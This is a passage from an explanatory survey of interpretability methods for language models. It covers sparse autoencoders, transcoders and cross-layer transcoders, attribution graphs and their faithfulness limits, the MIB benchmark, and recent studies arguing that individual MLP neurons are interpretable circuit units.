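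A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features, including passages without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that failed to activate it. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. However, the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and few features of any kind might meet such a strict standard.

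Ma and colleagues also show how the sparsity penalty could favour such cues. Suppose a reasoning passage activates one "wait" direction with strength 1, and the rest of the reasoning has the same total vector length but is spread over 100 other directions with strength 0.1 each. All the directions are at right angles, and the dictionary contains them all. With λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty lowers each feature's activity by 0.2, or to zero if it was smaller than that. The "wait" feature keeps a value of 0.8, but the other 100 features become inactive, so the rest of the reasoning ends up in the SAE's reconstruction error.

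## What do transcoders and attribution graphs add?

Each edge in a sparse feature circuit is a slope that holds only near the input used to compute it. This is because an MLP sits between one SAE feature and the next, and a feature's direction usually feeds many MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Suppose one neuron computes ReLU(h) and the feature adds 0.5 to h. If the rest of the input puts h at −2, the feature has no effect through this neuron, but if the rest puts h at 1, the neuron's output rises by 0.5. The same two features can therefore have a strong link on one sentence and none on another. SAEs don't remove this dependence on the input, because they describe the activations before and after the MLP but leave the MLP unchanged.

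Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained the dictionary on the MLP's computation instead. Their transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, y, so it can replace the MLP. An earlier feature s writes its decoder direction d_s to the residual stream, and a later feature t reads the stream through its encoder row e_t. Ignoring the normalisation before each layer, the direct link between them is the dot product d_s · e_t, which is the same for every model input. If it equals 0.6, each unit of s's activation adds 0.6 to the input of t.

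It is less clear whether transcoders are also better dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that transcoders matched or beat SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models in Dunefsky's experiments, but did worse in all six layers of Gemma 2 2B that Google DeepMind tested. A transcoder's task is harder because it must predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, while an SAE on the MLP's output receives that output as its input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear path from the transcoder's input to its output. The resulting transcoders had more interpretable features than SAEs that did the same damage to the model's predictions.

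### Features that write to many layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, the same feature tends to appear in many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. One likely reason is that the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer in many models, so a model has to keep amplifying any information that later layers use.

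Their cross-layer transcoder merges such chains. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

where a_1 holds the feature activations at layer 1, and so on. Training covers all layers at once and minimises

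L = Σ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over features. The vector w_i is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts active features. If c‖w_i‖ is 4, an activation of 0.1 adds 0.38λ to the loss, an activation of 1 adds 0.999λ, and an activation of 10 adds only slightly more than an activation of 1.

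Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest Haiku transcoder averaged 235 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the smaller model, the figures were 88 and 11.5%.

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder, while leaving attention unchanged, produces the "replacement model". With the 10-million-feature dictionary, its most likely next word matched that of the original 18-layer model in about 50% of cases. The test included only words that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so that easy continuations didn't inflate the figure. The replacement model often departs from the original because an error in one layer changes what all later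 layers receive. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports the same pattern in an image model. Replacing the last few MLPs made little difference, but replacing all of them for every image patch hurt performance.

### Tracing one prompt

To explain a particular output, researchers need a model that matches the original more closely. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took in the original model. They then add the reconstruction error back as a constant at every layer and position. The resulting local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original.

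As in sparse feature circuits, the error terms guarantee that match for any dictionary. The benefit is that each feature's input is now a plain sum. The edge from source s to target t is

edge = a_s × w_(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w_(s→t) adds up every linear route between the two, through the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. Take a feature that promotes plural verbs after "The parents" and becomes active when its input exceeds 1.0:

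| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plural noun" feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| "Family members" feature | 1.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Embedding of "parents" | 1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Error node | 1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The edges sum to 1.6, so the target feature is active with a value of 1.6. Removing the "plural noun" feature, whose edge is 1.2, would lower the sum to 0.4 and switch the target off, reducing its activation by 1.6. So even in this model, the edges add up to a feature's input, but they don't necessarily equal the effects of ablation.

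An attribution graph consists of the nodes and edges for one prompt. Unlike activation patching, building the graph doesn't require a second prompt for comparison. The graph accounts for a feature's whole input, so it also includes features that any similar prompt would activate, such as one for "this is a maths problem".

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is to prune it. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the "plural noun" feature gets 1.2/2.2, or 55%. The strength of a path is the product of the scaled edges along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold,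 while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%.

"Explained behaviour" here means the graph's completeness score, which is the share of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, that comes from features and embeddings instead of error nodes. Higher is better, and the score is unrelated to the completeness of a circuit under ablation. The stricter replacement score counts only the paths to the output that start at the prompt, not those that start at an error node. In a three-step chain where 80% of the input at each step comes from the previous node and 20% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

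Shorter chains therefore get better replacement scores at the same error rate. On one prompt, the cross-layer graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. The completeness scores are close, which suggests that much of the difference in replacement on this prompt comes from the cross-layer graph having fewer steps. Having fewer steps is an improvement only if the model's own computation also lacks the missing steps.

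### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct association between the two cities.

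Lindsey and colleagues labelled the features in the pruned graph and grouped those with similar roles by hand. "Dallas" features fed "Texas" features, while "capital" features fed a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes led to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed the "Texas" features, so the two explanations can both be true.

After fixing the labels and groups, the researchers intervened on the original model. They suppressed each group by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals led to completions that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt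 about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of these effects were bound to occur because the intervention holds MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and within that range a feature's direct effect on another follows from the same weights that the graph uses. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. The swap is hard to explain unless the model has an intermediate representation of the state that later layers use. But the swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through that representation rather than the shortcut. Arora and colleagues later repeated the case with MLP neurons.

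Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. Other groups have since rebuilt the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for it. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that cross-layer transcoders found interesting structure but may have broken the mechanism down differently from other methods. Researchers have also extended transcoder-based tracing to models that process images and text together (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026)) and to a model that generates images (*DifFRACT* (2026)).

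### Why the model looked there

Freezing attention keeps the edges linear, but then the graph can't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

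In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the activation at the position that attends (the query), a fixed matrix W_QK, and the activation at the position it might attend to (the key). If both activations are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

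score = Σ f_i g_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms for constants and errors

Here f_i and g_j are the feature activations on the query and key sides. If a query feature has activation 2, a key feature has activation 3, and their interaction is 0.5, the pair adds 3.0 to the score.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to tokens partly based on whether they were names of aunts or uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

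In another case, the researchers found a mechanism they hadn't expected. When the model was asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they clashed. The model didn't seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one given. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

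To identify the heads responsible for an edge, Kamath and colleagues needed features at every layer, because the number of paths through heads grows exponentially with the distance between two features. They used SAEs on the residual stream, which accumulated less error than the alternatives, but this brings back the nonlinear MLP steps that transcoders had removed. The method also explains a head's score at each position separately, although the attention pattern depends on how the scores compare across positions.

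With a replacement for attention layers, researchers would not have to go back to SAEs. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported early attempts at Anthropic to deal with attention features spread over several heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which approximates an attention layer with thousands of small heads. Only a few heads are active at a time, and each head writes along a single direction. Many of Lorsa's parameters initially went unused. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) sharply reduced the number of unused parameters by initializing each small head within the directions that the original head uses.

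The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced public graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas question. The graphs show attention features as nodes, along with the pairs of query and key features that explain where each one attends. Using both replacements can let a graph cover more of the computation, but their reconstruction errors add up.

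*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training it further to remove most attention connections. On ten graphs from GPT-2, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer attention heads than in the ordinary model. The resulting explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not solve the task the same way as the original.

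### The cost of training

A cross-layer transcoder for a 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices, one for each pair of a source layer and the same or a later target layer, while per-layer transcoders need 36. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for the 9B version about 3,800 hours. They found that cross-layer transcoders did at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same amount of computing, because the cross-layer ones need fewer features. They add that per-layer transcoders can still produce useful graphs.

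In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made training on Qwen3-8B more efficient. Their method keeps the 360 strongest features on each token, whichever of the model's 36 layers they occur in. In the table, a feature counts as dead if it was never active in about 8 million tokens.

| Sparsity method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
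| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| TopK, ten features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| TopK, shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement over JumpReLU comes from TopK itself, since sharing the budget of active features across layers adds only about half a percentage point. The JumpReLU baseline used a different sparsity penalty from Anthropic's. Fixing the number of active features lets the program skip most of the decoder, which made each training step 2.9 times faster. The graphs also had higher completeness and replacement scores.

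### The same output by another route

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs by a different computation, just as two programs can sort a list with different algorithms and return the same result. An explanation based on the transcoder would then fail on inputs where its outputs differ from the MLP's. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement between the two computations mechanistic faithfulness.

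Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that transcoders introduced this risk. An SAE only describes an activation, so a valid description can be inconvenient without being misleading about the computation. Olah's example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number in its input. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this correctly, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values of each number. Olah then made the input (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …) account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for that input, although the layer processes it like any other. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three.

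In a simplified version, the memorised feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it writes its value to the first three outputs. On (1, 1, 1) it equals 1, and all three outputs are right. On (0.5, 1, 1) it equals 0.5 and writes 0.5 to all three, but the correct outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1. A researcher reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the first input affects the second and third outputs.

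Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a transcoder will preserve the full model's predictions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains transcoders with an extra loss term that helps their outputs work with the layers that follow. Without that term, reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's predictions moved further from the original model's.

To test mechanistic faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and measured how much downstream features changed in the original model. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted, which is good support for using the graph to decide which features to test.

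A broader test makes the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compares the effects on the residual stream. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least 0.36 (1 − 0.8²), so nearly all the error at that layer comes from a difference in direction. Over further layers, the direction drifted gradually, while the size of the effect could be far off, possibly because the local replacement model freezes its normalisation factors. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly less faithful on this test. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities, but their errors grew a little faster after several layers.

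These results are hard to reconcile with how well the case-study interventions worked. But a graph can pass those tests even if some of its individual edges are wrong, because the interventions changed whole groups of features, often strongly, and the case studies checked only whether other groups and the answer moved in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues also usually picked the intervention layer that gave the largest effect.

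Olah suggests training transcoders to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of slopes of each output with respect to each input. In the toy example, this almost entirely removed the memorised feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used the Jacobian to test existing transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched its slopes at least as well as the transcoder did. Most of the transcoder's agreement came from features that closely resemble single neurons. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match, because superposition would add small slopes that aren't worth modelling, but that doesn't explain why the agreement is so concentrated in neuron-like features.

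### Skipped steps

Cross-layer features can write a later layer's result directly from an earlier layer, so a graph built from them may skip steps the model actually takes. Per-layer transcoders limit this risk because they must reproduce each MLP's output from that MLP's input. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case of such skipping in the Copenhagen example. With per-layer transcoders, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph showed none of this.

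*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small hand-built network that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)". The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer, including one feature for each of the four inputs that make the expression true. Per-layer transcoders recovered the two steps.

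The loss function encourages this because an extra decoder vector adds little to the penalty once a feature is active. Two decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √2, or about 1.41, when they belong to one feature, but their lengths add up to 2 when they belong to separate features. The tanh makes the difference larger, since it is nearly flat for an active feature.

The forum version of the paper includes checks for signs of the same bias in language models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had about the same number in each. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the cross-layer attribution to the answer came from the first two layers.

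Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph had features for present-tense verbs in lists, which worked together with features for words about selling. The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. Suppressing the per-layer verb features changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence, which is evidence that the model has a general mechanism for verb forms. However, the researchers say they don't know which graph is more accurate.

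One reader objected that this transcoder may have missed a feature. The reply was that the loss makes such omissions likely, and the proposed remedy was to penalise each decoder vector's length separately. But another reader had tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how features were distributed across the layers.

Zhuo and colleagues' results suggest that the bias toward early layers needn't be extreme. Their transcoder used the most features in layer 16 of 36, where reconstruction is hard, and fewer than one per token in the last layer. Layer 3 still received almost 14 features per token, far more than its low reconstruction error would justify, which is consistent with early features doing some of the work of later layers. To find out whether a particular graph skips a step, a researcher can't rely on these counts and has to block what one layer passes to the next in the original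 model. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably just reinforcing the same feature. If it stops, the later layer was using an intermediate result that the graph should include.

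## Are dictionary features better circuit units than neurons?

Every dictionary takes computing time to train and leaves a reconstruction error, which a circuit must include as error nodes. A model's own neurons and coordinates have neither drawback, so dictionary features are worth using only if they are clearly better units. For several years, most circuit researchers assumed they were. In 2025 and 2026, a benchmark and a series of neuron studies tested that assumption.

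### One benchmark, two tracks

MIB, a benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, has one track for each line of research. The circuit track scores methods that search for the parts of a model behind a behaviour. The variable track scores methods that split an activation into units and pick out the ones that carry a given concept. Both tracks use the same four tasks. Researchers had already studied two of them in detail, IOI and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. The other two, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object and ARC's easy and hard school science questions, were largely new to this kind of work. The variable track also uses RAVEL's questions about cities. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

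Circuit searches usually rank edges and keep those above a threshold, so the quality of a circuit depends on the threshold as well as the method. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Their integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the faithfulness curve and a horizontal line at 1, so zero is best. Their circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so a circuit can score higher by favouring the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

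Random edge rankings have a CMD of about 0.75. A method gets this score if its circuits have zero faithfulness until they contain half the edges, after which faithfulness rises linearly to 1 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). But circuits with less than 10% of the edges cover only a tenth of the horizontal axis, so a method can have a good CMD even if its smallest circuits, the only ones a person could read, are mediocre.

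Hanna and colleagues' method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, did best on average. On IOI, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models. Methods that select whole nodes did much worse, partly because the benchmark counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. Patching every edge directly, which the gradient methods approximate, was best for GPT-2 small (0.02) but scored 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also note that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

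### Swapping one concept

In the variable track, a method has to find the units that carry one variable of a hypothesised algorithm. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm works out the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the original question has options labelled A to D, and a second question has options labelled P to S with the right answer in second place. Swapping in the position variable from the second question should make the model answer "B", the label of the original question's second option. Swapping in the answer letter instead should make it answer "Q".

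Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to swap in the residual stream. DAS learns its directions from the swaps. Three other methods use fixed directions (coordinates, principal components or SAE features) and learn only a mask that selects some of them. The fifth method swaps the whole vector. The SAEs come from the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. The table gives each method's interchange intervention accuracy, in percent, at its best layer.

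| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer order, ARC Easy | Gemma-2-2B | 88 | 80 | 81 | 70 | 74 |
| Answer order, ARC Easy | Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 82 | 83 | 67 | 72 |
| Answer order, colour questions | Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 84 | 81 | 65 | 77 |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2-2B | 85 | 71 | 70 | 72 | 62 |
| Carried 1 in addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 65 | 58 | 56 | 55 | 45 |
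| Carried 1 in addition | Gemma-2-2B | 35 | 43 | 44 | 44 | 35 |

SAE features beat coordinates by one point on continents and clearly lost to them on answer order. The near ties on arithmetic are weak evidence about which unit is better, because Gemma's scores are at chance and Llama's show only faint signs of success. These models may not have a "carry the one" variable at all, or may not store it linearly.

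On answer order, the SAE features did worse than swapping the whole vector. A mask that selected every feature should come close to a whole-vector swap, so either the dictionaries lose information that the model uses or training failed to find the best mask. A mask can select hundreds of coordinates at once, so the strong result for coordinates doesn't show that any single one means "second answer". DAS did best, which suggests that the variable lies along directions that the SAEs did not learn and that are not aligned with the axes.

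Mueller and colleagues summarise the result by saying that SAE features are no better than "neurons", by which they mean coordinates. This track did not include MLP neurons.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit methods that three other teams submitted to the benchmark. One method averages the edge scores of three attribution methods and a learned mask. It scored a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for the benchmark's best gradient method. Another recomputes the scores on resampled training data and drops edges whose effect changes sign. These changes improved CPR on IOI in Llama-3.1 from 2.08 to 2.39, but worsened CMD on the colour questions in the same model from 0.14 to 0.45.

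Only one team entered the variable track, and it improved on the baselines with low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. The improvement warrants caution because Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible nonlinear map can reach perfect accuracy on a model that can't do the task. Their maps failed on sentences with unfamiliar names, however, and MIB's private IOI test uses names that don't occur in the training data, so the benchmark has some protection against this problem on that task.

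### Why neurons looked worse than they were

Marks and colleagues found that feature circuits were far smaller than "neuron" circuits, but their "neurons" were also coordinates. Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four kinds of agreement sentences and added MLP neurons, which earlier circuit studies had mostly left out. When they chose units with integrated gradients, a comparable circuit needed about 100 times as many MLP output coordinates as MLP neurons.

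Their explanation is that the nonlinear function gives the neurons a privileged basis, which encourages concepts to line up with the axes. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), the ReLU outputs (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes what the layer computes, so the neuron axes are special in a way that the residual stream's axes are not.

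After the nonlinearity, the down projection mixes the neurons' activations into every output coordinate. In pythia-1b, a single active neuron adds a vector with 2,048 entries, nearly all nonzero, to the residual stream. If one neuron determined whether the model predicted "is" or "are", a circuit of neurons would need only that unit, while a circuit of output coordinates might need hundreds to carry the same signal.

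With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP neurons. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), which needed one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences, in a model with about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token. RelP helped SAEs on the MLP outputs only slightly and SAEs on the residual stream not at all. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion, as did a version that chose the neurons without using partner sentences.

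This is strong evidence that Marks and colleagues' comparison exaggerated the advantage of dictionaries. The test even favoured SAEs in one respect, since their circuits could include error nodes, which neurons don't need. But a circuit of 200 neurons doesn't fully explain subject-verb agreement, because it leaves out the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb, and these keep running during the test. The edges are also much less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

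### Dallas again, without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues then put 50 state-capital questions to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, following the example that Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. For the question about Dallas, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's top five next words. They picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions looked especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those from the earlier study, although the model and units differ.

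To test the groups, they multiplied each one's activations by a constant. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing "Texas", for instance, made the model answer with the capitals of other states. Scaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

Some neurons fit their group names only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and a "say Austin" neuron promotes words that end in "un". The researchers also picked 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions, already knowing the earlier study's categories, which made a match more likely. The interventions are better evidence than the grouping because the researchers' expectations could not have caused the change in the answer.

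Arora and colleagues point out that the cross-layer transcoder study never ran the obvious control of tracing its graphs with neurons instead of learned features. It compared its features only with neurons chosen by how active they were. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that much of a transcoder's agreement with the real MLP comes from features resembling single neurons, which suggests that the control would have been informative.

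### What single neurons mean

A behaviour can depend on few neurons even if each of them responds to many unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* challenged the belief that most neurons respond this way. Cammarata, who had helped establish that belief, presented the essay as a working hypothesis. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah had found the original example of superposition, a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car signal spreads into dog neurons. According to the essay, no later neuron recovers the car signal from those neurons, so the network wasn't storing it there.

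Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that later became standard, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that combined cars with something unrelated.

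For language models, the essay counts "poles", the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation. Modern MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and the product can be positive or negative. Its sign determines whether the neuron adds its fixed output vector or the opposite vector, so a neuron's two poles can have different jobs. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

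The figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron detected "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and counts the offshoots as part of the main job, but under a stricter definition the same neuron could be polysemantic. The figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A *Titanic* neuron's strong activations concern the ship, while its weak ones include other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata warns against treating the percentage as precise.

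In November, the interpretability company Goodfire followed with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations on every token raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and the model would typically give the right token about 6% less probability.

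Tigges and colleagues sorted each neuron's strong activations by function instead of topic. They traced which earlier neurons drove an activation and which later ones it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A Colorado neuron, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text is seldom close to the neuron's topic. In a harder test, the researchers used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, then replaced the real values in the model with the simulated ones. This repaired 73% of the repairable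 damage from ablating the neuron. Unlike the usual label tests for SAE features, this test scores a description by its effect on the model's predictions. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view by looking at neurons' outputs. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, came out two weeks after Goodfire published. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote the Gospel of John. It adds "John" to the residual stream in both cases, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention the name.

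Shone and Dunlap read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a linear map that turns an activation in the middle of the model into the words it makes more likely later on. In about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This presumably excludes neurons that add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, since they never add both together. The lens also averages gradients over many token positions, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average.

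Shone and Dunlap also tested two other objections to neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, although researchers had suspected that a direction means different things in different layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so facts did turn out to be spread out. But those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read them.

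In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether neurons are useful in practice. They selected neurons by top passages, descriptions and J-lens readings, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning also helped auditors find behaviours deliberately trained into a model.

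### How far the neuron results extend

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model, and it leaves out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings this down to 12%. In models without experts, the share falls as models grow, but the number of neurons rises:

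| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts are compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons because the two tests differ. The agreement test held all other neurons at their averages and measured one choice between two verbs. This test sets the other neurons to zero, and the model has to keep its whole distribution over next words. A person could perhaps study the neurons behind one choice, but not those behind everything the model does on one token.

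According to the same post, the experts' neurons may look so selective because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody had yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

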